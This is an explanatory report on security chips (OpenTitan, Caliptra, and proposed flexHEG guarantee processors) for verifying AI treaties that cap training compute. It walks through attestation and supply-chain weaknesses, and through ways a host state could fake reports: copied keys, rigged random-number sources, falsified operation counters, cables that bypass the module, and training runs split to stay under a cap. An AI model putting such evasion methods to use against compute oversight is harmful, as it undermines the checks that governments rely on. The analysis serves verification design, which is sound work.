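# Open-source and jointly designed security chips for verifying AI treaties

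## Why rival states would need a security chip that both can trust

A security module is a separate chip or small circuit board that holds cryptographic keys, checks the software of the machine around it and signs reports about what that machine is doing. Many phones, laptops and servers already have one, mostly to stop attackers from loading altered software. AI governance researchers have proposed a more demanding use, in which modules in data centres would let one state check whether another is keeping to an agreement on AI. Developers train the most capable AI models by running thousands of specialised processors, known as AI chips or accelerators, for months at a time. A rule about very large training runs therefore applies to specific hardware in specific buildings.

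States could send inspectors instead, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this physical access can often substitute for technical devices that do not exist yet. But an inspector who sees enough to confirm how a rival trained a model may also learn how to copy it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Ideally, a neutral third party would inspect everything and report only whether the state had complied, but they think it extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust. Their proposal, flexHEG for short, replaces the third party with a device. But whoever designs and manufactures the device answers to a government, so rival states may not trust it either.

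No known treaty uses such a module today. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, cautions that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies involved.

Diplomacy is at an even earlier stage. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI risks, but a Brookings Institution fellow quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A Taiwanese news report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the follow-up round. No public confirmation that it took place has surfaced, and The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the dialogue's status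 in December as unclear. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### One claim, step by step

In any such arrangement, the host state is the one whose data centres the modules monitor, and the inspecting state is the one that relies on the modules' reports.

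Suppose a treaty caps any single training run at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic additions and multiplications that make up training. The host state has a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, each of which sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform 10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 operations, roughly 3.5 × 10^25. That is about a third of the cap, which the same machines would take about 289 days to reach. The host state wants to prove that it stayed under the cap without revealing the actual figure, which would help a rival estimate how large and costly the model is. Petrie and colleagues describe devices for this kind of claim, which add up detailed records and reveal only that a total is below an agreed number.

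A simplified version of the exchange runs as follows.

1. Before it enters service, the module generates a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays inside the module. The inspecting state records the public key.
2. When the module powers up, a short program that the factory fixed permanently in the circuitry computes a fingerprint of the firmware, meaning the replaceable software that the module runs. It compares the result with the fingerprint of the version both states approved, and starts the firmware only if the two match.
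3. The firmware keeps a count of the work that its accelerators do. Modules across the data centre combine their counts over encrypted links.
4. The inspecting state sends a fresh random number and asks for a report.
5. The module writes a message containing a fingerprint of the finished model, the statement "total below 10^26 FLOP", the fingerprint of its own firmware and the random number. It then uses the private key to compute a signature over the whole message.
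6. The inspecting state checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed a single character, the check fails. The random number rules out a recording of some earlier report.

The message includes an attestation, which identifies the module and the code it is running. Without it, the recipient would not know which program produced the count.

A successful check in step 6 shows only that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message. To conclude that the host state respected the cap, the inspecting state must also assume that no copy of the key exists outside the module, that the approved firmware actually ran, that it counted correctly, and that the module could monitor all the work of its accelerators. It must also assume that the host state does not have another 10,000 accelerators somewhere else. No module can verify that last assumption, and Baker and colleagues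 treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task. They also want several largely independent kinds of evidence, including whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, so that a treaty would not depend on one device.

The assumptions about the key and the firmware both depend on the root of trust, the component that must work correctly for any other security check in the device to be reliable. In the example, it consists of the fixed start-up program and the circuits that run it and guard the key. The start-up program checks the firmware, but is not itself checked by anything inside the module. If a circuit reported the approved fingerprint regardless of which firmware it had loaded, every later step would proceed as before, and the inspecting state would receive a false statement with a valid signature.

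### Two opposite fears

The inspecting state fears a false report. The host state has the module in its possession, as much time as it wants, and government laboratories. Scher and Thiergart also assume that well-resourced states will be the ones trying to cheat. They identify the private key as the main weakness of chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracts the key can make a chip appear to be anywhere. A host state that extracted the module's key could likewise sign any compute total it chose. If the host state helped make the module, it may not need to extract the key, because it could have kept a copy.

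The host state fears that the module could be used for spying, sabotage or remote shut-off. In the flexHEG design, an auxiliary chip called the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes in either direction. This would make it an ideal place for a rival to spy on a state that regards its models as strategic assets. In the flexHEG proposal, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a module might stop its AI chip from working unless it receives a firmware update at regular intervals, for instance every three months, so whoever can withhold the update can idle a data centre. They also describe an optional response to tampering in which the device blows microscopic fuses and permanently ruins the AI chip. To guard against abuse, they would separate the tamper circuits from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set them off remotely,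 and they say a group of states could share control of the rules. Baker and colleagues similarly want several parties to approve any enforcement action. A module that can only report, and cannot block anything, would remove much of the worry about shut-off but would not reduce the risk of leakage.

Suspicion of this kind already affects ordinary trade. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, over alleged backdoors in the H20, a processor made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or remote off-switches, but a customer with only the finished chip can do little to verify the denial.

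The obvious remedies conflict. The inspecting state wants a sealed device that the host state cannot open, ideally in a secure enclosure, a casing that shows signs of tampering or erases the device's keys when someone breaks in. The host state wants to open the device and see what it does. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be both host and inspector, so each would have both fears and want both remedies. Neither could trust a module that the other's industry built to a secret design.

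Petrie and colleagues answer that the design must be fully open source and auditable, and that all relevant parties must be satisfied with the monitoring of the supply chain. The host state can tolerate a sealed device if both states know exactly what is in it. OpenTitan and Caliptra are the best-known published designs for roots of trust, although their developers designed them for commercial computers, not treaties. However, publishing a design doesn't prove that the chip in the data centre matches it.

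### From specification to installed module

Many people and companies handle a chip before it reaches a server. Engineers write a specification, then describe the circuit in source code at register-transfer level (RTL). Software translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. More software arranges the gates and wires into a layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. A specialised workshop transfers the layout to masks, the plates through which light projects the pattern. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other parties' designs, uses the masks to build hundreds or thousands of copies on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Another plant cuts up the wafer, encases the chips and tests them. Finally, the module must receive its cryptographic keys and be installed.

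An insider at any of these links could introduce a hardware Trojan (a deliberate hidden change to the circuit) or undermine the module in some other way. In the table, "the other side" means the state that does not control the step.

| Link | Who could alter the chip or weaken it | What the other side could see |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The drafters, by choosing a weak algorithm or allowing an unnecessary command | All of it, if both states have to approve the text |
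| RTL | Anyone who can get a change into the source code | All of it, if the project publishes the code |
| Netlist | The engineers who run the translation software, or its vendor | A great deal, given the file: a program can test whether the gates are logically equivalent to the RTL |
| Layout | The layout team, or the supplier of the standard cells (ready-made drawings of single gates) | Usually little, because the drawing contains material that the foundry keeps confidential |
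| Masks | The mask workshop | Nothing, without inspectors on site or access to the workshop's files |
| Wafer | The foundry | Nothing from outside; a laboratory can strip a sample layer by layer and photograph it, which destroys the sample |
| Package | The packaging and testing plant, which could add a component or swap the chip | Added components, with X-rays, but hardly a fine change to the circuit |
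| Key loading | Whoever operates the equipment that supplies or registers the keys | The procedure, if its observers are present; afterwards, nothing |
| Installation | The host state's technicians, who could wire a path around the module | A lot during a visit; between visits, only what seals and enclosures reveal |

Verification becomes much harder once the layout is made into a physical chip. Before then, the design consists of files. Both states can hold identical copies, check them with their own software in their own laboratories and argue about the results, and the only obstacle is that companies may not release the files. From the masks onward, the states have to inspect physical objects. Two chips from one wafer can differ, so a clean result for the chip in the laboratory is evidence, but not proof, that the one in the data centre is also clean. The states need to establish conformity,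 meaning that the fabricated chip is the circuit its published design describes. Baker and colleagues list a version of this as an open research problem, namely how to determine whether a chip's scanned layout matches its source code.

Key loading poses a different problem because a copied key leaves no mark on the chip. Even a perfect scan would not reveal that a foreign government had a copy of the module's private key. The usual remedy is to have the chip generate its own key and never release it. That helps, but the key's security then depends on the circuit that supplies the random numbers. If a Trojan makes those numbers predictable, its author can calculate the key without touching the module.

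The fear at each link in the supply chain depends on who controls that link. If the host state's foundry makes the wafers, the inspecting state has to worry about a weakened key, while if the inspecting state's foundry makes them, the host state has to worry about a hidden off-switch.

### Why the chip should be small

All this checking would be impractical for an AI accelerator. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, and its design is among the company's most valuable secrets. A security chip that only has to store keys, check firmware and sign messages can be built with a few million logic gates. Auditors can read the source code for a design of that size and, for the most sensitive parts, try to prove mathematically that the circuit never does certain things, such as put the private key on an output pin.

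It also helps that the chip can be slow, since a treaty report can take a second to sign without causing problems. The designers can leave out the complex circuitry that fast processors use to predict upcoming instructions and work on many at once, which has caused many security flaws. They can also choose an older manufacturing process, which many more factories can use and which makes larger wires and transistors that are easier to examine under a microscope. Because the chips are cheap, inspectors can afford to destroy a good number as samples, whereas an accelerator can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

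A dedicated chip also has few legitimate behaviours, so auditors can list every message it may receive or send and treat anything else as a fault. They could not write such a list for a processor that customers buy to run whatever they like. The chip's design can also stay the same for years while accelerators change, so the two states would not have to repeat the audit for each new generation.

The drawback is that a small, slow chip cannot monitor very much. In the example, it has to count operations inside accelerators that do millions of times more work than it does. If it relies on figures from the accelerator, both states must again trust the large chip that nobody can audit. It could instead get the figures from a device that monitors the accelerator's data traffic, but a device fast enough to do that can't be as small or as slow.

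## What OpenTitan and Caliptra contain, and what they leave unpublished

OpenTitan and Caliptra are small security designs with public source code. Earl Grey, OpenTitan's main design, is a complete chip that sits on a circuit board beside the processors it protects. Caliptra is a block of circuitry built into a larger chip, such as a server processor or an AI accelerator. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). Google founded OpenTitan in 2018 with lowRISC, a British non-profit that now looks after the project. Caliptra began in the Open Compute Project, an association of data-centre companies. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, hosts Caliptra's code.

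Both designs protect a machine in two ways as it starts up. In secure boot, the device runs only programs with a valid signature from an approved party. In measured boot, the device computes a fingerprint of each program before running it and stores the result, called a measurement, so that an outsider can check later which code ran. A treaty would rely heavily on measured boot because the inspecting state would not be present to watch the machine load its software.

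### Earl Grey from power-on to a signed report

Earl Grey is a tiny computer by data-centre standards. Its Ibex processor runs at 100 megahertz, with 32 kilobytes of permanent start-up code, one megabyte of flash memory for replaceable software and 128 kilobytes of working memory. OpenTitan's datasheet also lists separate circuits for encryption and hashing, and a second copy of Ibex that runs in lockstep with the first. If an attacker disturbs one copy, for instance with a laser pulse, the two copies' results no longer match and the chip can raise an alarm.

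Another two kilobytes are one-time-programmable memory, in which the factory can set each bit once and nobody can set it back. This memory holds the chip's root key and its life-cycle state. A new chip starts in a test state, in which engineers can inspect it with a debugger. Before delivery, the factory moves it to a production state, which blocks that access. Another state lets the maker debug chips again when customers return them as faulty.

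When the chip powers on, Ibex runs the start-up code in its read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can alter after manufacture. Another circuit hashes the ROM after each reset to guard against faults, but this doesn't protect against a dishonest factory, which would have made both the ROM and the circuit. The start-up code finds the next program, ROM_EXT, in flash and checks its signature against public keys of the Silicon Creator, OpenTitan's name for the organisation that sets up the chip at manufacture. ROM_EXT then checks the first program of the Silicon Owner, meaning whoever controls the device at the time, before the owner's software takes over. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, a chip can change owners but always keeps the same Silicon Creator.

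Meanwhile a circuit called the key manager derives the chip's keys. It follows DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. DICE repeats one basic step:

next secret = F(current secret, measurement of the next program)

F is a one-way function, so a program cannot compute the earlier secret from its own. Each stage derives a key pair from its secret, signs a certificate for the next stage's key pair, and erases its secret before handing over control.

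In Earl Grey's first step, F combines the root key with a constant built into the gates, a second secret stored in flash, the chip's identification number, its life-cycle and debug states, a hash of the ROM and a value that stands for ROM_EXT. The result determines the Creator Identity, a key pair whose public half the Silicon Creator certifies at the factory. The next step adds a secret for the current owner and a value for the owner's software, and its result determines the Owner Identity. Because the debug state is one of the inputs, a chip returned to a debugging state ends up with different keys, and its signatures no longer match the public key that the inspecting country recorded.

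Whether a change to ROM_EXT also changes the chip's identity key depends on a choice by the manufacturer. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* allows the key calculation to include either a hash of ROM_EXT or a tag that stays the same across approved updates. The tag suits a company that wants its chips to keep their identity after a bug fix. A treaty would need the hash, because with the tag the Silicon Creator could replace ROM_EXT without changing the key.

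OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes the chain of certificates behind the chip's final report. The first certificate records whether the chip is in normal or debug mode and includes the hashes of the ROM and ROM_EXT. The second covers the owner's first program. The owner's software can then create further keys, have the Owner Identity certify them and sign any statement, in a format that OpenTitan leaves to the owner. In the earlier example of a compute cap, the two states would have to write this last layer themselves, including the statement "total below 10^26 FLOP".

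All of this depends on good random numbers. Earl Grey gets them from an analogue circuit that turns physical noise into four streams of bits, which digital circuits then filter, test and expand. The tests can detect a source that is stuck or produces too many ones, but not one that secretly computes its bits with a good cipher. Those bits would pass every statistical test, yet whoever designed the source could predict them all.

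### Caliptra and Darjeeling inside a larger chip

Caliptra's processor starts, builds its keys in under 200 milliseconds and then sits idle until the surrounding chip asks for something. Requests go through a mailbox, a shared area of memory where another processor leaves a command and later collects the answer. In passive mode, the simpler of Caliptra's two modes, a start-up runs like this:

1. Caliptra and the larger chip begin running their own ROM code, and the larger chip waits until Caliptra signals that it is ready.
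2. The larger chip puts Caliptra's firmware into the mailbox. Caliptra checks the signature, measures the firmware and starts it.
3. From then on, each program on the larger chip measures the next one and deposits the result in Caliptra before running it.
4. The larger chip can now ask Caliptra for a signed report of the deposited measurements.

In step 3, Caliptra receives only measurements of the programs from the rest of the chip, not the programs themselves. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a draft of version 2.1, lists false measurements from the larger chip in its table of attacks and countermeasures, but leaves the countermeasure blank. Version 2.0, from July 2025, added a subsystem mode in which Caliptra checks the firmware of the chip's control processor before it runs, then authorises the rest of the chip's firmware piece by piece. In this mode, more of the decision about which firmware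 may run takes place in circuitry whose design anyone can read.

Caliptra's keys show DICE layer by layer:

- The unique device secret comes from a random seed that the factory burns into fuses in encrypted form. Only Caliptra's hardware has the key to decrypt it.
- The initial device identity (IDevID) is a key pair that Caliptra derives from this secret and the chip's vendor certifies.
- The local device identity (LDevID) mixes in up to two 16-byte random values that the buyer can burn into further fuses after delivery.
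- The next key pair depends on the first piece of firmware and on whether debugging is on.
- The last one depends on the firmware that runs after that.

If the buyer has not added a value of their own, anyone with a copy of the unique device secret can calculate every later key, because the firmware and its measurements are public. The CHIPS Alliance created the LDevID for buyers who worry that someone copied the secret in the supply chain, and rival states would have a very similar worry. However, the scheme assumes that the buyer is honest, and under a treaty the buyer would be the host state. The inspecting state would need assurance that the added value came from a random source that the host could not read.

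OpenTitan has its own design, Darjeeling, for use inside a larger chip. Its purpose is close to Caliptra's, and OpenTitan's list of hardware blocks includes a mailbox and a memory-transfer controller for the integrated version. Caliptra's developers kept their design minimal and expect chip makers to adopt the code unmodified. Darjeeling is a fuller secure execution environment, and OpenTitan's *Datasheets* lists attestation as one of several applications. Caliptra's developers are adapting OpenTitan circuits, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), so a flaw in a shared circuit could affect both projects.

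### Which products contain them

According to OpenTitan's *Since 2018*, the Earl Grey design went to the factory in November 2023, and Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chip company, began producing chips for sale in February 2025. Google announced on 4 March 2026 that Chromebooks with the chip were on the market. TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow* reports that the first models were the Dell Chromebook 11 CC11260 and its 2-in-1 version.

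Google also expected to have Earl Grey working in its data centres later in 2026. It is unclear whether that happened. lowRISC's project page, *OpenTitan*, mentions "several Google products and services" without naming any. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, from Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute that tested the chip, says in one paragraph that Earl Grey will go into Google data centres "soon" and in another that it is already "integrated into servers".

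Darjeeling is in production server chips from Rivos, which announced in October 2025 that it had loaded the first secrets into them. Neither the Nuvoton chips nor the Rivos chips are sold on the open market, so a laboratory that wanted to examine a production Earl Grey would probably have to take one out of a Chromebook.

According to the roadmap that OpenTitan (2026) published in July, the chip's successor, Earl Grey 2, will add signatures that should withstand quantum computers, a faster control connection for data-centre equipment, and CHERI, a hardware technique that stops programs from accessing memory outside their own. Engineers will continue developing it in public through the first half of 2027. It also moves to a newer manufacturing process and, according to OpenTitan's draft datasheet, replaces flash and fuses with a newer kind of memory. These changes make commercial sense, but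 an older process would be preferable for a treaty, so the states might do better to keep the first version.

Less is on record about Caliptra. The CHIPS Alliance released version 1.0 of the specification in March 2024 and version 2.0 in July 2025. The specification lists commitments to use Caliptra in AMD's server chips and in the chips that Google and Microsoft design for their own clouds, but these are plans, and it names no models. One named product that uses Caliptra is a Rambus security design, which is a building block for chip designers rather than a finished chip. EE World, a trade publication, reports that Rambus is shipping the design, which surrounds an unmodified Caliptra core with protected memory, a second processor and defences against physical attacks.

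### What is public and what is not

Anyone can download the source code of both designs and simulate a complete start-up. OpenTitan's code is about 445,000 lines of SystemVerilog, a language for describing and testing circuits, and the project runs more than 40,000 tests on it every night. These files alone are not enough to manufacture OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip.

| Part of Earl Grey | Public | Not public |
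|---|---|---|
| Digital circuits: processor, cryptography, key manager, life-cycle controller | RTL and specifications | Layout of the manufactured chip |
| Software | Start-up code and cryptographic library | Software that chip vendors add |
| Flash and one-time-programmable memory | RTL of the controllers, and models for simulation | The memory circuits themselves |
| Analogue circuits: random source, clocks, power, tamper sensors | Description of their connections to the rest of the chip | The circuits themselves |
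| Tests | Test plans, the tests, and a catalogue of physical attacks to try | Full verification reports (for members) |
| Key loading | A general specification and a key-management tool | The factory's actual procedure and records |
| Guidance for manufacturers | Technical documentation | Documents on integration and certification, tool settings and checklists for the final release to the factory (for members) |

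The last row comes from the membership scheme that lowRISC (2026) introduced in January. Members at the lowest of three levels get the full verification reports. The middle level adds the tool settings and the documents on integration and certification, and only the top level includes the factory checklists. Top-level members also learn about security flaws before the fix is ready. A government could probably see many of these documents, because public bodies can negotiate a free membership. The memory and analogue circuits are harder to get, because they belong to foundries and chip vendors.

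The analogue circuits are the most troubling gap. They include the source of the random numbers, on which the secrecy of the module's private key depends. Simulation cannot test this source, because the public files replace it with an artificial one. The tamper sensors are in the same closed block. Under OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*, Nuvoton controls most of the protective settings, which the start-up code copies from one-time-programmable memory. Two states could therefore agree that the circuit is sound and still receive a chip with some sensors switched off, unless they also checked the settings.

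Even the published RTL cannot match the production chip exactly. Earl Grey's key manager uses a secret constant built into the gates, and Caliptra decrypts its device secret with a key held only in the hardware. These values must be left out of the public source code to stay secret. Both states would therefore have to agree in advance which differences between a manufactured chip and the public code are legitimate.

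The process for loading keys is partly public. OpenTitan allows either the chip to generate its own secrets, which never leave it, or a factory machine to generate and inject them, which is faster. The first method would clearly be better for a treaty, but chips made either way look the same from outside. Under OpenTitan's provisioning specification, neither the foundry nor the packaging plant is trusted with any secrets, and a sealed machine on the factory floor handles the keys. The specification also assumes that the foundry and the packaging plant do not collude to attack the check that identifies genuine chips. That may be reasonable for two separate companies in ordinary business, but one government could give orders to both.

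Caliptra offers a third method, which combines the chip's own random number with a value from outside. If the chip mixes them properly, an attacker would have to know both, so a rigged generator or a dishonest factory alone would not be enough.

Caliptra's developers publish the RTL and firmware and leave the physical side to each chip maker. The specification excludes foundry components, analogue circuits, protection in the physical layout, testing after manufacture, certification, and the security of the factory that loads the secrets into the chip. Each company that adopts Caliptra handles these in its own way, usually in private, so two chips with identical Caliptra code could deserve very different levels of trust.

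### What a treaty module would still need

Neither design can observe an AI workload. Measured boot identifies the programs that started, but an accelerator can run the same approved firmware in a small, permitted training run and a large, forbidden one. Both designs are also too slow to monitor the traffic between accelerators. The fastest connection in the Earl Grey 2 datasheet, a four-wire link at 48 megahertz, carries at most 24 megabytes a second. The links between Nvidia's H100 accelerators carry up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, more than 37,000 times as much. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose would have to be a new design, though it could use OpenTitan or Caliptra to protect its keys and check its firmware. The two states would also have to write the program that counts operations and make sure the host state could not reset the count by cutting the power.

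Control over updates is another gap. OpenTitan lets the owner alone decide which software to load, and Google advertises this as an advantage because customers no longer depend on another party's signature. A host state that owned the chip could load a program that misreported the count, although the certificates should show that the program had changed. An inspecting state with the same control could load a program to spy on the host. Whichever state is the owner, the Silicon Creator can replace ROM_EXT without that state's signature. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* lets either the Silicon Creator or the current owner endorse a new owner, whereas a treaty would require both states to consent.

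Caliptra comes closer, because its firmware carries two signatures, one from the chip's vendor and one from its owner. If the larger chip stores a fingerprint of the owner's key in fuses, Caliptra rejects firmware that doesn't have both. If two states took these roles, neither could change Caliptra's firmware alone. For larger groups, or for OpenTitan, cryptographers can split one signing key into shares so that several parties must cooperate to sign. The chip would then need no new circuitry, but the states would have to create the shares together without any of them ever holding the whole key.

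Finally, the commercial designers planned for attackers weaker than a host state. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks in which someone opens the chip's package or strips its layers, and it only recommends protection against attackers who disturb the chip or measure its power use. Earl Grey has built-in defences against both of these last two kinds of attacker. Either design would still need a secure enclosure to protect it from a host state, and neither project supplies one.

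## Separate security modules compared with circuits inside the AI chip

The flexHEG proposal would add two features that OpenTitan and Caliptra lack for a treaty. A guarantee processor would observe the AI workload, and a secure enclosure around that processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory is meant to protect them from a host state with its own laboratories. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) keeps the guarantee processor and the enclosure separate so that different parties could design and manufacture them. It leaves open whether the guarantee processor should be an on-die block, meaning circuitry in the same piece of silicon as the AI processor, or a separate device such as a plug-in card. That choice largely determines whether a rival state could inspect the guarantee processor and how many years both states would have to wait for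 it.

### What the guarantee processor sees, signs and blocks

In the strongest version of the design, the guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne call a device in this position an interlock. It can read the traffic, sign statements about it and refuse to pass it on. It also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure, so it controls which other machines can use the data. A group of accelerators would form a cluster as follows:

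1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its intended recipients. In a stricter version, it also asks an outside body for permission.
3. It generates a random session key and sends this to each approved recipient, encrypted with that recipient's public key.
4. It encrypts all its outgoing data with the session key.

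An accelerator that is not on the list cannot decrypt the data it receives, so the host state cannot add undeclared machines to a training run. But every recipient holds a copy of the sender's session key, so if the host state breaks into one enclosure, it can read what the connected senders transmit and forge messages from them.

To count operations across a cluster, each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator that contributed to its data. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back. If the logs held only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. Separate entries let A record 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A log for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes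 that accelerators exchange.

The host state could also try to split one large run into several small ones by stopping just below the cap, exporting the half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor should vouch for data from outside, or that the interlock should accept it only after a long delay. The delay would slow this kind of cheating but not stop it. With a cap of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, a run of 10^27 would take at least 30 months.

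However, an interlock cannot directly measure the arithmetic inside the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne assume that it can get a local count of operations from the instructions it passes on, from power use, or from performance counters, which are circuits that tally the accelerator's operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers today's counters the weakest option against a determined adversary, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. Instructions are good evidence only if the accelerator carries them out faithfully. Power use is hard to falsify without physical changes, but gives only a rough figure. The operation count, which is the most important number in the report under a compute cap, would therefore still depend partly on the closed chip.

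### How much a small processor can check

The guarantee processor could reduce this dependence by redoing some of the accelerator's work. The host's software would declare each operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and the guarantee processor would recompute randomly chosen parts of the result. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be as fast as one of the 192 processing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would require computing power equal to about 0.5% of the whole chip's.

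Half a percent of an AI accelerator's computing power is far more than a typical security chip can supply. Nvidia's older and slower H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, and a 192nd of that is about 10^13. Earl Grey's 100-megahertz processor completes at most one instruction per cycle, or 10^8 a second, so it is roughly 100,000 times too slow. A chip that was fast enough would be more like a small AI accelerator. Its multiplication circuits would be repetitive and fairly easy to audit, but it would be larger and hotter than Earl Grey and would probably need a newer manufacturing process.

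A treaty may not need that much, and Petrie and Aarne say that less could be workable. When two 8,192-by-8,192 tables of eight-bit whole numbers are multiplied, each number in the result requires 8,192 multiplications, about as many additions and 16 kilobytes of input. Allowing for the instructions that fetch the data, Earl Grey might recompute about 1,000 of these numbers a second. That would require about 16 megabytes of input a second, and the fastest link on Earl Grey's planned successor can carry 24 megabytes a second. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator starts around ten large operations a second, so Earl Grey could check about 100 numbers from each. If 5% of the numbers in a result were false, the chance that all 100 samples would miss them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Checking the floating-point numbers common in AI training would take longer, because Earl Grey has no special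 circuitry for them, but even a tenth as many samples would soon expose a host that faked results on a large scale.

Sampling cannot detect undeclared work. A host could run a small, declared job correctly and use the rest of the time for a forbidden one, so the modules would also have to account for the accelerator's total time or energy. Sampling also fails if the guarantee processor receives false inputs and outputs.

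Baker and colleagues describe a different division of labour, in which devices in the data centre would record the traffic between chips and a small cluster that both states physically guard would do the heavy analysis. The modules could then be simpler, but the host would have to send some of its most sensitive data to a building that its rival helps to guard.

### A block inside the accelerator

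A security circuit inside the AI chip could monitor the chip's activity most closely, because it can sit beside the memory controller and the arithmetic units. The host state would need advanced tools, such as a focused ion beam, to alter signals that never leave the silicon. The same masks print the circuit and the rest of the chip, so nobody could divert chips before the circuit was added.

The block would also take up little space. Ansari describes a proposal by James Petrie for security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which would disable parts of the chip once a usage allowance ran out. Ten thousand blocks would add at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's total.

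Auditing the security block would not reveal problems in the rest of the chip that could undermine it. Even if the block were a perfect copy of a published design such as Caliptra, and both states had checked every line of its code, it would still receive its figures from a counter in the closed part of the accelerator. If that counter skips every second operation, the block signs half the true total, and the signature is valid. The closed part could also contain a route to the network that bypasses the block. It also supplies the block's power and clock signals, and a well-timed disturbance to the power can make an unprotected processor accept firmware with a bad signature.

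Physical inspection is also awkward, because checking what the block is connected to would require a laboratory to photograph the surrounding circuits, which the accelerator's designer wants to keep secret. The block must also use the accelerator's own manufacturing process, whose transistors are among the smallest in production. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that smaller features and more layers of wiring make a chip harder to attack but also make Trojans harder for defenders to find.

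Accelerators already contain processors that could do some of the work of a security module. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small control cores on each of its AI chips, and some of them can reach the chip's entire memory. New firmware might turn these cores into guarantee processors without new hardware. However, the firmware would need Nvidia's signature, so China would have to trust an American company. The United States would likewise have to trust Huawei if the accelerators were Huawei's.

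A chiplet, a separate small die in the same package as the accelerator, would be easier to inspect. Both states could examine samples before assembly without seeing the accelerator's design, although they would still have to trust that the accelerator could not bypass the chiplet. The guarantee processor could instead go in the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the accelerator. These stacks hold the model during training, so the processor could take snapshots and recheck calculations directly. But current memory stacks have little or no computing ability, and manufacturers such as Samsung are still trying to add it.

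### A module outside the accelerator

States can examine a security module in its own package without looking inside the accelerator, so the inspection doesn't expose the accelerator's trade secrets. However, the module can monitor only the signals that reach its pins.

A plug-in card could use a spare expansion slot in the server to read the accelerator's memory. The data would pass through several other components, and a skilled attacker might alter one of them so that the card received the memory contents of a harmless job instead. As of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which protects data while the chip is processing it, also blocked outside devices from reading that memory.

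Many servers have a replaceable control module that manages the machine and monitors its power use. A version built for treaty verification would be easy to install and unlikely to slow the accelerators. But it would sit outside the main data path, so the host could feed it false readings more easily.

Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for outside developers to start. All data for other servers passes through it, and a host that falsified this traffic would spoil its own training run. Amazon already fits its own network cards in the NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators, so replacing the standard card is practical. The card would miss data exchanged between accelerators in the same rack, which travels over separate links. On the H100, these links can carry seven times as much data as the path towards the wider network, which carries 128 gigabytes a second.

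The blind spot matters less for a cap on very large runs than these figures suggest. If each accelerator sustained 2 × 10^15 operations per second, five times the rate in the earlier example, one rack of 72 would need about 22 years to reach 10^26 operations. To break the cap within months, a host would have to connect many racks, and the network cards would carry the traffic between them.

Modern network cards handle up to 100 gigabytes a second, so a practical interlock would combine fast encryption circuits and a buffer with a small, trusted processor that holds the keys and reads samples from the buffer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic towards the network would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of an H100's, compared with 3% for the links between accelerators and 11% for all memory traffic. The last figure is a reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure.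 The two states would also have to audit the encryption circuits, because AES-GCM, the method Petrie and Aarne suggest, can reveal its secret key if the circuits use the same one-time number twice. Ansari says nobody has published a figure for the slowdown from passing all of an accelerator's traffic through a guarantee processor.

Any outside module also depends on being wired correctly. The host could connect the module to an idle accelerator and do the forbidden work on another, or add a cable that bypasses it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing, in which components check each other's identity and will not work with a substitute. They cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres, so taking hardware apart on an industrial scale is a realistic threat. But pairing requires help from the accelerator's manufacturer. Without that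 help, only the enclosure and regular inspections can show that the module is still connected to the right machine.

| Placement | What it can observe | Could the host fake its inputs? | Can the other state inspect it without learning trade secrets? | Retrofit? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
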